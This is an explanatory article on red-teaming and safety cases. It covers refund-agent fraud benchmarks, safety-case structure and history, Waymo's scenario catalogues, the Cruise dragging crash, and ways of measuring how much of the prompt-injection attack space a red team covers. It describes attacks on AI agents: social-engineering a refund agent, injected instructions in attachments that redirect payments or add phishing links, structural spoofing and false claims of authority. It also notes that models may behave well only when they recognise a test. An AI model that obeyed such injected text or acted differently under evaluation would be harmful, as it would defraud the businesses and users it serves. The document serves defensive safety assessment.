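# Scenario-based red-teaming and safety cases for AI systems

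## What a scenario, a red team and a safety case are

In scenario-based red-teaming, testers describe a situation in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system could do harm, or someone could use it to do harm, and then try to bring that situation about under controlled conditions. A safety case is a step-by-step argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Developers of the most capable AI models use red-teaming results as part of the evidence for their safety cases.

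Red-teaming takes its name from military exercises in which one group plays the enemy. Safety cases come from heavy industry, where the operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways wrote them for regulators. It is hard to base a safety case on red-teaming because testers invent a limited number of situations, while millions of people use a public AI system. The safety case must therefore include reasons to think the test results apply to that wider use.

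### From a feared harm to a test result

Safety engineers start from hazards, which are potential sources of harm. A risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) takes both definitions from an international safety standard.

An online shop might let an AI agent handle returns. An agent here is a language model that can use software tools, for example to look up an order or pay a refund. The hazard is that the agent can send money based on a conversation with a stranger. The harm would be a refund to someone who isn't entitled to it.

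A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, by what steps and with what resources. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) considers customers who try, for their own gain, to exploit an agent bound by refund or cancellation rules. Its simulated attacker knows the company's policy and uses it to plan an approach. The attacker in *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has only the chat and cannot see the policy or the tools. Withstanding this uninformed attacker does not establish that an agent would resist a customer who has read the refund rules, which many shops publish.

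A scenario is more specific than a threat model. It describes a situation in which harm could occur, including the actor, the system, the setting and the course of events. In one TACT-Bench scenario, a customer asks for a refund as a new gift card, sent to an email address that is not on the account. The shop's policy requires prior approval, which the customer does not have. Hashemi Rad and colleagues invented the attacks first, then made sure the policy explicitly prohibited each outcome the attacker wanted, so an agent that gives in breaks a rule in its own instructions.

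Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or do harm. Here a second language model plays the customer. It has a story, a persona and a set of persuasion tactics, such as urgency or claims of authority, and it changes its approach when the agent being tested resists. The agent works in a mock shop with 33 tools and a database. At the end, a program checks whether the agent used any tool forbidden in that scenario and whether the database is in the state that correct handling would have produced.

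Without tests that require the agent to grant a permitted request, an agent that refused everything would get a perfect score. The database check catches such an agent. After trying all its tactics, the simulated customer asks for something the policy allows, if such an option exists, and the agent fails if it still refuses. In a separate matched test, a customer asks for the refund on a gift card already on the account, which the policy permits.

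Red teams usually report the attack success rate as their main result. This is the share of attempted attacks that produce the unwanted behaviour, and it can be high. Pai and Xian (2026), in *FraudBench*, tested four banking agents on 107 fraud tasks, and the agents handled between 49% and 65% of the tasks safely. The agents' failure rates are not quite attack success rates, because an agent that refused could still fail by giving a wrong reason when it passed the caller to a human. Pai and Xian ran each task once and call the results preliminary.

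Suppose instead that the refund agent passes every time. This is a null result, meaning that the testers observed no harmful behaviour. The agent may be robust, or the test may be too weak to reveal the fault. A positive control, which is a system that testers know has the fault, helps them tell which. The shop could delete the approval rule from a copy of the agent's instructions and run the same scenario with that copy. If the simulated customer still cannot get the gift card, something is wrong with the test. To avoid a related mistake, Pai and Xian checked by hand that their simulated caller delivered each attack, since a caller that stalls makes any agent look safe.

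A sound test can still be narrow. Coverage is the share of a defined space of scenarios or failure types that a set of tests has exercised. TACT-Bench contains 2,024 adversarial tasks, but all of them are variations on 17 hand-written attacks meant to cheat a shop. Hashemi Rad and colleagues varied the tone, the pacing, the customer details and what happens earlier in the conversation. These variations show whether an agent's resistance depends on wording, but they don't add new types of attack.

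### The parts of a safety case

The shop cannot decide from a pass rate alone whether to switch the agent on. As Kelly (2011) writes in *Introduction to Safety Cases*, "Argument without Evidence is unfounded" and "Evidence without Argument is unexplained".

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four parts:

- The objective defines "safe enough". In their sketch for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, the yearly probability of an event that kills 1,000 people or more must stay below one in ten million.
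- The argument breaks the objective down into smaller claims and explains why, if those hold, the objective holds too.
- The evidence is whatever supports the smaller claims: test results, expert judgements, forecasts, records of how the developer works.
- The scope is the system, setting and period for which the case is meant to hold. The sketch leaves room for a year of expected improvement in how people prompt the model and what software they build around it. Once improvements use up that room, the developer has to write a new case.

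The developer bears the burden of proof, so reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise. A list of good practices the developer followed does not count as an argument, because the objective concerns outcomes.

For the shop, a sensible objective concerns money, and the red team has measured only one of the quantities that matter:

expected loss = number of attempts × share that succeed × average loss per success

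The other two have to come from elsewhere. With invented figures, the whole case might look like this in claims-argument-evidence form, one of the two common layouts for safety cases:

- Claim: over the next six months, in the shop's web chat, wrongly paid refunds will cost less than £50 per 1,000 conversations.
  - Argument: the loss is a product of three quantities, so a ceiling on each puts a ceiling on the whole.
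    - Sub-claim: at most 1 conversation in 200 is an attempt to cheat. Evidence: fraud records from a year of chats with human staff.
    - Sub-claim: at most 1 attempt in 10 succeeds. Evidence: the red team's results on the refund scenarios, with the positive control.
    - Sub-claim: no success costs more than £80. Evidence: a limit in the payment system, and a test of that limit.

The ceilings multiply to £40, so the claim follows if the sub-claims are true. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of some object, an argument as the rule that connects the claim to what people already know or assume, and evidence as the material that establishes the facts.

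A reviewer would look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. The fraud records are easy to doubt because they date from when cheats dealt with human staff, and attempts may increase once people learn that a machine now decides. The six-month scope is also open to doubt, because if the shop rents its language model from another company, that company may update the model partway through. Lee and colleagues single out this problem as a difference between AI and older engineered systems.

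Some authors write defeaters into the tree itself, as *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) does in a worked case for a coding agent. The decision there is whether to pay for further work, so the top claim is only that developers could make a case for deployment once they have put the specified controls in place and gathered the evidence.

The other common layout is Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that engineers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. Goals branch down through strategies into smaller goals and end in "solutions", which are references to evidence. In Kelly's example, the top goal is that a control system is safe. The smaller goals are that one hazard has been eliminated, that a second has less than a one-in-a-million chance of occurring per year, and that a third has less than a one-in-a-thousand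 chance. The two layouts use the word "argument" slightly differently. Buhl and colleagues point out that in the claims-argument-evidence form it refers to the link between a particular claim and its support. They follow Goal Structuring Notation and use it for the hierarchy of claims.

### Where safety cases come from

The nuclear industry was the first in Britain to adopt safety cases. After a fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957, Parliament passed the Nuclear Installations Act of 1959 and revised it in 1965, creating a licensing scheme that required them. Safety cases later spread to other British industries, mostly after accidents (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016, *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*).

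The best known of these happened on 6 July 1988, when the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea exploded and burned, killing 167 people. A public inquiry led by Lord Cullen recommended a new approach, and regulations made in 1992 required operators to submit a safety case for each installation to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British safety regulator. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) describes what a safety case had to contain. Operators had to show that they had adequate systems for managing safety, and that they had reduced or would reduce the risks from major accidents to the lowest reasonably practicable level. From the end of November 1995, nobody could lawfully run an installation on the British continental shelf without a safety case that HSE had accepted.

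The main test of whether a system is "acceptably safe" is whether its risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The test comes from a 1949 court judgment that British regulators still apply to employers. An operator must take a further safety measure unless the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to prevent five workers from bruising their knees is obviously disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously proportionate. Because the disproportion must be gross, an operator may have to take a measure even when the sacrifice outweighs the benefit.

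Sujan and colleagues place this weighing in a middle region of "tolerable" risk. No operator may run a system whose risk is above this region, and nobody needs to do more about a risk that falls below it. The risk that remains after all safeguards are in place is called the residual risk. It is rarely zero, and somebody has to decide to accept it. By the same reasoning, a shop that loses £40 per 1,000 conversations need not pay a person to check every refund. The method is harder to apply when the feared harm is the end of civilisation. Feakins and colleagues observe that the severity of an existential catastrophe would appear to be infinite even when its probability is negligible, and they offer the ALARP principle as a way to still reach a decision.

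The railways adopted safety cases under 1994 regulations, after the King's Cross underground fire, the Clapham rail crash and the decision to privatise the network. In civil aviation, providers of ground-based services write safety cases, but aircraft certification does not require them. Accident rates in that field are extremely low, so a safety case is evidently not the only way to make a system safe. Sujan and colleagues found that industries had adopted safety cases because they seemed sensible, without measured proof that they worked better than the alternatives.

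Research on safety cases for frontier AI began in 2024. Besides the work of Buhl and colleagues, it included a long report, *Safety Cases*, by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), and a research programme at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety policies.

Testing took on a different role when safety cases were adopted for AI. When aircraft engineers test what a bird strike does to a propeller, they already have a specification, a design and good reasons to expect a certain outcome. Lee and colleagues stress that AI developers train a model and then find out what it can do. Red-teaming is one of their main ways of finding out, so AI safety cases rely on it far more than aircraft safety cases rely on testing. Some safety engineers think AI safety cases rely on it too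 much.

### Three kinds of test and the arguments they support

Clymer and colleagues sorted the arguments open to an AI developer into families, and each family calls for a different kind of test.

An inability argument holds that a system is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing. It depends on tests of what a model can do. Evaluators don't want to test the harmful act itself, so they use proxy tasks, which are safe tasks that stand in for a step of it. In the structure that Clymer and colleagues lay out, a red team first works out how users, or the AI system itself, could cause the harm if every restriction were removed. The red team then designs proxy tasks that a system would have to complete to carry out those plans. If the model fails them, the developer can argue that it could not carry out the plans.

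Test results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. Clymer and colleagues want the model to fail the proxy tasks even after its developers have trained it on them. A success proves that the model has the ability, but a failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the red team may have missed a plan or a user may later build better software around the model. Uplift is how much using the model increases a person's chance of causing harm. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards.

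The shop can't make an inability argument for the refund agent, since it installed the agent to pay refunds. It needs a safeguards argument, which is that the system is capable of the harm but protective measures stop its misuse. The way to test this argument is to attack those measures, as the gift-card scenario does. One successful attack proves that the measures have a gap. A long run of failed attacks supports the argument only for attackers who are no more skilled, patient or well informed than the red team. An oversight argument, which Clymer and colleagues call "control", is that monitoring and restrictions would prevent serious harm even if the AI system itself tried to cause it.

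A trustworthiness argument claims that a system could do harm but reliably does not. To support one, testers need to know what a model tends to do when nobody is trying to make it misbehave. For example, when a customer asks where a parcel is, the tester checks whether the agent pays out a refund that nobody requested. Good behaviour in such a test is weak evidence if real use differs from the test conditions, or if the model misbehaves only on rare inputs that the testers never tried. Another difficulty is evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition, right or wrong, that it is being tested. If good behaviour depends on that recognition, the results don't show how the model behaves outside tests.

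The families overlap. Clymer and colleagues count resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to drop its rules) as a form of trustworthiness, though it works as a safeguard when a person is trying to do harm. They also describe a fourth family, deference, in which AI advisers that have already earned trust vouch for other AI systems.

In 2024, Clymer and colleagues expected developers to argue first from inability, then to move through control and trustworthiness to deference as models grew more powerful. Buhl and colleagues also expected early safety cases to rest on inability. They did not expect this to last as models grew more capable, because developers can no longer argue that a model is safe because it is too weak once it crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

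## Scenario catalogues for driverless cars

The safety case for a driverless car has to show that the car reliably avoids killing people. The developer cannot argue that the car is unable to kill, because any moving car can. Much of the evidence comes from large catalogues of test scenarios, which developers turned to partly because of cost. Developers could test driver-assistance systems by driving many kilometres, but Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, judged this too expensive for cars that drive themselves. They proposed deliberately varying the driving situations and documenting how engineers arrived at each one.

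### From a sentence to a test

A scenario catalogue is bounded by the car's operational design domain, the conditions in which the developer intends the car to drive itself, such as the area, road types, speed limits, weather and time of day. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) compares two such domains at Waymo, a robotaxi company. Waymo's first service, in the suburbs around Chandler, Arizona, used roads with limits of up to 45 mph and included roundabouts. For San Francisco and downtown Phoenix, Waymo lowered the maximum to 30 mph. These areas had no roundabouts, but the cars had to cross light-rail tracks. The testers could therefore drop the roundabout scenarios but had to write new ones for light rail.

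Within the domain, Menzel and colleagues distinguish three levels of detail. A functional scenario describes a situation in words, so that experts can discuss it. A logical scenario turns the description into variables and gives each a range. A concrete scenario fixes one value for every variable, so that a simulator or a test-track crew can run it again and again. Here is a cut-in at each level, with invented numbers:

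| Level | The cut-in |
|---|---|
| Functional | On a motorway, a slower car in the next lane moves in front of the automated car. |
| Logical | Automated car: 60–130 km/h. Other car: 40–110 km/h. Gap when the other car crosses the line: 5–60 m. Duration of the lane change: 2–6 s. |
| Concrete | Automated car: 100 km/h. Other car: 80 km/h. Gap: 20 m. Duration: 3 s. |

In the concrete version, the automated car closes the gap at 20 km/h, or 5.6 metres per second. If it starts braking one second after the other car crosses the line, 14.4 metres remain, and gentle braking of about 1.1 m/s² prevents a collision. If the gap is 5 metres and the speeds are the same, the cars collide after 0.9 seconds, before braking begins. One logical scenario can therefore include both an easy test and one that a driver with a one-second reaction time is certain to fail.

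Engineers need to decide which collisions count against the car. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) defines a test case as a scenario plus pass/fail criteria. United Nations (UN) Regulation 157 (2021), which covers automated lane-keeping systems, requires the system to avoid any collision that a skilled and attentive human driver could have prevented. Its cut-in clause, which the legal database Lexploria reproduces, applies this to a slower car that moves into the lane at a steady speed. The system must avoid hitting that car if, among other conditions, the car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

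The choice of variables also affects the result. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) compared real traffic situations with the simplified versions that Regulation 157 uses, and found that the simplification significantly changed the simulated outcomes. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) suggests how this can happen. Its 136 cut-ins come from recordings of German motorway traffic, and eight start with a gap of less than 5 metres. The simulation replaced each driver's actual path with a smooth, symmetrical curve, which tended to make the lane changes slightly less aggressive than the real ones, so a car could pass the simulated cut-in but crash in the real situation.

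Testers must also choose when a scenario begins. Under Regulation 157, it begins when the lane change starts. *Parameterisation of lane-change scenarios from real-world data* (2022) describes an alternative that begins five seconds before any sideways movement, which gives the automated car time to respond to what happens before the cut-in.

### Known and unknown hazards

A car in perfect working order can still cause a crash if its designers specified the wrong behaviour or its sensors and software are not good enough for the situation. The international standard ISO 21448 covers these "functional insufficiencies". Its aim is "safety of the intended functionality", defined as the absence of unreasonable risk from these insufficiencies (ISO, 2022).

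The standard sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Engineers shrink the set of known hazardous scenarios by improving the car or by narrowing its operational design domain. They shrink the set of unknown hazardous scenarios by searching for them, so that they can fix the ones they find. According to ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, the developer needs proof that the car behaves safely in the known scenarios and that it is sufficiently unlikely to meet unknown, unsafe ones.

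It is hard to prove that a scenario catalogue is complete, because nobody can count situations that nobody has thought of. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) explains that Waymo looks, among other things, at how often it still discovers new scenarios with a high potential for injury. A falling rate suggests that fewer remain to be found, provided the search has not become repetitive.

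Kusano and colleagues report that experts start Waymo's list of scenarios by combining types of road user, manoeuvres and road features. They discard combinations that cannot lead to a conflict, such as two cars that approach from opposite directions and both turn right. The team then checks the list against crash records. Police reports contain little about how the vehicles moved before the impact, and many minor crashes go unreported, so the team also uses dashcam footage and studies that filmed ordinary drivers.

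Driving logs show how a new city is different. Before Waymo launched in San Francisco, its test vehicles encountered eight to nine times as many pedestrians in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix as in Chandler. Crowds of more than 20 pedestrians in a ten-second window were 50 times more likely in San Francisco. The team responded with scenarios in which someone breaks out of a crowd into the car's path, and one in which a person jumps from the back of a double-parked truck.

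Engineers can also have a program search for failures in simulation, choosing each new scenario based on where the car has done badly so far. This can uncover failures that no expert imagined. But each software release then faces different tests, which makes it hard to tell whether it is better than the last one. Waymo keeps a fixed set of scenarios for its collision tests and looks for unexpected failures by other means.

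### Three ways to count coverage

Suppose a logical scenario has ten parameters and the engineers pick four values for each. The simplest measure, coverage by parameter range, is the share of these values that the tests have used at least once. Since each test uses one value of every parameter, four tests can reach 100%. This is a weak result, because a crash often depends on several conditions at once.

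Testing every combination of ten parameters with four values each would take 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 tests. Engineers can instead require every pair of values from different parameters to appear together in at least one test. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, so there are 45 × 16 = 720 pairs of values to cover. A single test covers 45 of them. At least 16 tests are necessary, because each test includes only one of the 16 combinations for any two parameters. A careful arrangement covers all 720 in 28 tests.

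Pairwise coverage can miss any failure that needs three conditions. The car might brake too late only when the sun is low, the road is wet and a motorcycle cuts in. The 28 tests will include every pair of these conditions, but perhaps never all three. There are 120 ways to choose three parameters and 64 combinations of values for each choice, which makes 7,680 triples. Since one test covers 120 triples, 28 tests cover at most 3,360, or 44%. Pairwise testing also leaves out the values between the four the engineers picked, and any parameter they did not list. Menzel and colleagues complained more broadly that combinatorial methods generate tests systematically but provide no way to determine what coverage would be meaningful.

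Coverage by exposure tries to provide this by weighting scenarios according to how often they occur on real roads. In *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023), a collision is reasonably foreseeable if the likelihood of encountering it in real life is above a chosen threshold. The method estimates from data how likely each set of parameter values is, draws random scenarios from that distribution and simulates them. For cut-ins, the quantity of interest would be:

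expected crashes per hour = cut-ins per hour × average probability of a crash per cut-in

The average weights each kind of cut-in by how often it occurs in traffic. These frequency estimates are weakest for rare, dangerous cut-ins, where there is least data. Eight recorded cut-ins at under 5 metres give little basis for estimating how often such cut-ins happen at each speed.

The three measures can produce very different figures for the same catalogue, so a coverage figure means little until the developer explains which space it refers to and why that space is the right one. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, leaves that explanation to the developer's safety case and sets no pass mark.

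### Waymo's tests and its crash record

Kusano and colleagues ran more than 13,000 concrete scenarios for San Francisco and downtown Phoenix. Each begins with another road user doing something surprising, and nearly half involve a pedestrian or cyclist. The tests run in simulation, mostly on sensor data that the team recorded on a test track.

Waymo compares its car with a computer model of a driver who is never impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict, which no human driver manages all the time. In reconstructions of real fatal crashes, this model reduced the risk of serious injury by 84% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. Waymo sorted its scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict, so that good results with turning cars couldn't hide bad results with cyclists. It required its car to match or beat the model in each group on both collisions and serious injuries, and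 the car did.

This comparison would be uninformative if any driver could pass the test. Kusano and colleagues therefore varied the model's reaction time and checked whether its failure rate changed by a statistically significant amount. Where it did not, they added scenarios to the group. The slowed-down model serves much the same purpose as a positive control. The team also ran about 70 scenarios on a real track with dummy pedestrians and cyclists, and required the simulator to predict at least as many collisions as happened there.

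The team's most informative check measured the catalogue's coverage. During road testing in a new area, a human test driver sometimes took over from the car, and the engineers simulated what would have happened otherwise. They reviewed 419 simulated collisions in which another road user had started the conflict. Although Waymo had more than ten years of road testing behind it by then, its catalogue did not cover 106 of these collisions, or 25%. In 46 of the 106, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in a way that the testers had not anticipated. The team then added the missing scenarios.

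Waymo's safety case rests on more than the catalogue. Favarò and colleagues list twelve criteria that form its branches, none of them sufficient alone. Collision-avoidance testing is one, and others include the predicted rate of collisions per million miles, compliance with traffic rules, cybersecurity and the monitoring of cars in service. A safety board inside the company approves each software release and can limit how many miles the fleet drives, how those miles are divided among cities and how fast the rollout goes. These limits define the scope of the approval and reduce the damage if the tests have missed something.

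Favarò and colleagues do not publish the numerical targets, and the reviewers they describe work inside the company. Outsiders can learn more from crash data. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 3 crashes instead of 58. For crashes with any injury, the reduction is 82%. Waymo adjusted the human figures for where its cars drive in each city and, in the any-injury comparison, for unreported crashes.

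The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a crash rate 68% lower than human drivers' over about 50 million driverless miles, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. The rate was 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS had to judge from each report whether a human driver would have called the police, so the exact percentages depend on those judgements. Both analyses still find a large reduction overall. This is good evidence that Waymo's whole process has produced a car that is safer than the average human driver, but it cannot show how much the scenario catalogue contributed.

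### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a vehicle in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the next lane, in the path of a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi also hit her, then dragged her 20 feet and stopped with a rear wheel on her legs. She survived with severe injuries.

*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) traces the failures in the car's software. The software did not recognise that a vehicle in the next lane was about to hit a pedestrian, and it lost track of her after she was hit. When the car began to move again, the software did not account for having just run over someone, although her legs were partly in view of a camera. The car dragged her during a manoeuvre meant to make the situation safer. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) explains that the car was trying to reach a "minimal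 risk condition", a state in which a car that has had a crash or a fault poses as little danger as possible.

A catalogue could well have contained the beginning of this sequence. Waymo's includes pedestrians who emerge from crowds and from behind parked vehicles, and another car throwing a pedestrian into the lane is a rare but physically simple variation.

Adding more speeds, distances and lighting conditions to a catalogue like Waymo's would not have covered the dragging, because each scenario ends too early. Waymo's collision tests, as Kusano and colleagues described them in 2022, record whether the car hits someone and estimate the injury from the impact. A car that stopped and stayed put would get the same score as one that stopped and then drove on with a person underneath. The tests also leave out any later collision in which other road users run into the car after it has braked or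 swerved.

An analyst who started from the manoeuvre would have had a better chance of foreseeing the dragging. They could have asked when it is dangerous to move after a crash, and one fairly obvious answer is when someone is under the car, though this is easier to see in hindsight. A simple precaution could also have prevented the dragging, even if nobody had foreseen this particular sequence. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* suggests that a car that has hit a pedestrian should wait for confirmation from a remote human before it moves. Cruise had remote staff, but the car moved almost instantly, before they could assess the situation.

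Cruise then failed to volunteer to regulators that its car had dragged the pedestrian. Many of its leaders lost their jobs, and the company cut 24% of its workforce. Any safety case that relies on monitoring to catch what tests miss also depends on the company honestly reporting what it finds.

### The new UN regulation

Regulation 157 could rely on three types of critical scenario because it covers only lane keeping. For fully driverless cars, regulators have moved towards judging the developer's whole argument that the car is safe. On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global regulation on automated driving systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the regulation as built around a safety case and a safety management system. It also requires credible testing in simulation,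 on tracks and on real roads, according to S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems*.

The regulation has not yet completed the formal procedure. A notice from the United Nations (2026) records that the Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July 2026. Countries have six months from the notice to object, which takes the process into 2027.

### What does not carry over to general-purpose models

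Waymo could drop roundabouts from its tests because its cars would not encounter any. The developer of a general-purpose language model has no comparable limit on what to test, since people use the same model to write software, ask about an illness or draft a contract, and they can type anything. Even the refund agent, with its narrow job, receives free text from strangers. Testers can still define a space, such as a list of known attack types, and measure how much of it they have covered. But the result only measures coverage of that list, and they have no traffic records to check how well the list matches actual use.

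The other difference is that someone may choose the scenario to cause a failure. Other drivers make mistakes, but they rarely study a robotaxi's weaknesses. If a car fails in one of the 1,048,576 combinations, and all are equally likely, it fails about once in a million encounters. An attacker who finds the one combination that defeats a language model can use it every time and share it with others. Past frequency and coverage by exposure are therefore poor guides to risk against an attacker.

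Car engineers have mostly dealt with deliberate attacks separately from other hazards. The 2019 forerunner of ISO 21448 covered foreseeable misuse but excluded "feature abuse", meaning intentional alteration of how the system operates (ISO, 2019). Waymo assesses attackers under its cybersecurity criterion. According to Favarò and colleagues, the company rates a vulnerability by how hard an attack would be to develop and carry out, and by how much harm it could do.

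## Measuring what attacks on AI agents cover

A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that an AI agent reads while it works, such as an email, a web page or a calendar entry. The model may treat the hidden text as a command and act on it, so the attacker doesn't have to chat with the agent. For example, a customer's attachment could contain an instruction for the refund agent to pay the money into a different account.

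Testers cannot list every attack text, because an attacker can phrase the same instruction in endless ways. *SoK: PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) describes the space of attacks as "unbounded but not structureless". Red teams can therefore divide it into kinds of attack and count the kinds, though the count depends heavily on how they define each kind.

### Choosing what to count

A list of kinds is a taxonomy, and each kind on it is a unit. The usual measure is:

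coverage = units with at least one successful attack ÷ all units

*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) takes its units of coverage from PIAtlas, a taxonomy that sorts injections by how the attacker constructs the text. Its six classes include structural spoofing, in which the text imitates the format of a trusted message, and social engineering, which relies on pressures that also work on people. Together, the classes contain 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. The paper's red-teaming program, AutoPI, uses a language model to write an injection for each sub-technique and rework those that fail. In one test, a user asks an agent to send a colleague a summary of an article, and the attacker wants the agent to send the colleague a phishing link.

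*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes each attack with a triple (C, M, E), made up of a consequence, an injection method and the environment that holds the injected text. A PIAtlas technique does not specify the consequence or the environment. For the refund agent, a triple might be a payment to the wrong account, text that poses as a routine business record, and an email attachment. A triple counts as a vulnerability once a test has caused the consequence and the record of the agent's actions links it to the injected text. The search is open-ended, so there is no fixed total from which to calculate a percentage. The main result is instead the number of triples found, which reached 96 in the best run.

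Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, study jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker, and take their units from a content policy. With P policy categories and L languages:

coverage = (1 / PL) × Σₚ Σₗ [xₚₗ > N]

Here xₚₗ is the number of distinct successful prompts that the red team finds for category p in language l, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For Meta's Llama models, 14 categories and 8 languages make 112 cells. Hu and colleagues allow 10,000 attempts per cell and set N at 1,000, so a cell with 900 distinct successful attacks counts as uncovered. This threshold may help compare red-teaming programs, but anyone writing a safety case for the model would need to know about those 900 attacks.

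All of these measures count successes, so, as Hu and colleagues note, higher coverage can mean a better red team or a less safe model. AutoPI's broadest search succeeded with 31 of the 34 techniques against Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, but with only 9 against Claude Haiku 5.5, where it succeeded in 6 of 97 scenarios. A technique that failed hundreds of times adds nothing to the score, just like one that nobody tried. A safety case therefore also needs to report the share of units that the red team tried.

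Since one success marks a unit, one mistaken verdict can mark it wrongly. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave the same 1,040 responses to eight automated judges and got attack success rates ranging from 1.9% to 7.7%.

### Equal success, unequal coverage

Suppose the shop recognises ten injection techniques and runs two test suites of 100 attacks each against its agent. Suite A contains 50 attacks for each of two techniques, and suite B contains ten for each of the ten techniques. Twenty attacks succeed in each suite. In suite A, ten succeed for each technique, while in suite B, two or three succeed for each of eight techniques and none for the other two.

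| | Suite A | Suite B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 20% | 20% |
| Coverage | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Gini–Simpson index | 0.50 | 0.87 |

The last two rows measure diversity, or how evenly the successes are spread. If pₖ is the share of successes that use technique k, and K is the number of techniques:

normalised entropy = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ ÷ ln K

Gini–Simpson index = 1 − Σ pₖ²

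Normalised entropy is 0 when every success uses one technique and 1 when all techniques are equally common. The Gini–Simpson index is the probability that two successes drawn at random use different techniques. He, Mitra and colleagues report both because entropy is more sensitive to rare kinds of attack and the Gini–Simpson index to dominant ones. Hu and colleagues use a simpler measure. They group up to 1,000 successful prompts in each cell by topic, count the topics (nₚₗ) and take the average:

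diversity = (1 / PL) × Σₚ Σₗ nₚₗ

Now suppose the shop retrains its agent until it resists both of suite A's techniques, and nothing else changes. The attack success rate is then 0% on suite A but 16% on suite B, because six other techniques in suite B still work.

Real attack programs differ in the same way. Damianakis and Psounis compared AutoPI with Climbing the Hill, an attacker that learned by trial and error which injections succeed. Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many scenarios as AutoPI's broadest search, but used 21 techniques compared with AutoPI's 31. More than 99% of its successful attacks included a claim of authority.

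AutoPI has an advantage in this comparison because it writes its attacks from the same taxonomy used to score them. To limit this advantage, Damianakis and Psounis had a language model label every successful text without being shown which program wrote it. They also measured how much the texts differed in meaning, without using the taxonomy. On this measure, a third program, PIMiner, matched or beat AutoPI across the full set of scenarios. AutoPI led only in the scenarios that the benchmark's standard attack had failed to break. Part of AutoPI's lead in coverage may therefore come from measuring coverage with the taxonomy.

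ASPIRE combines a search for new vulnerabilities with a search that builds on known ones. When He, Mitra and colleagues ran each search alone, the one that built on known vulnerabilities had a higher success rate (45.5% against 40.0%) but found fewer distinct vulnerabilities (24 against 81).

The choice of measure can also change which defence looks best. On the AgentDojo benchmark, the defence PI-Guard lowered ASPIRE's success rate more than MELON did, from 52.4% to 42.0% compared with 51.0% for MELON. But MELON removed more of the distinct vulnerabilities, 18.8% compared with 12.5% for PI-Guard, according to Damianakis and Psounis. Neither defence reduced the number of injection methods that worked.

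Researchers have mostly reported success rates alone. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 66 gave an attack success rate and 11 evaluated the diversity of the attacks. They searched for papers in June 2025, so the review predates the systems described here.

### What a narrow search misses

An attacker needs only one technique that works. Let R(c) be the share of scenarios in which an agent withstands the best attacker limited to techniques in class c. A red team that tests only some classes learns the lowest R(c) among those, but R(c) may be much lower for a class it didn't test.

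An adaptive attacker, which revises its text after each failure, may not find a model's weakest point unless testers tell it where to look. Damianakis and Psounis cite evidence of this from Google's safety and security report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts. When the attacker had to use a single technique, a form of structural spoofing, the model withstood it in only 36% of the same scenarios. In at least 24% of the scenarios, the general attacker failed even though an attack it was free to use would have worked. A safety case that used the 60% figure to measure robustness would have badly overstated it.

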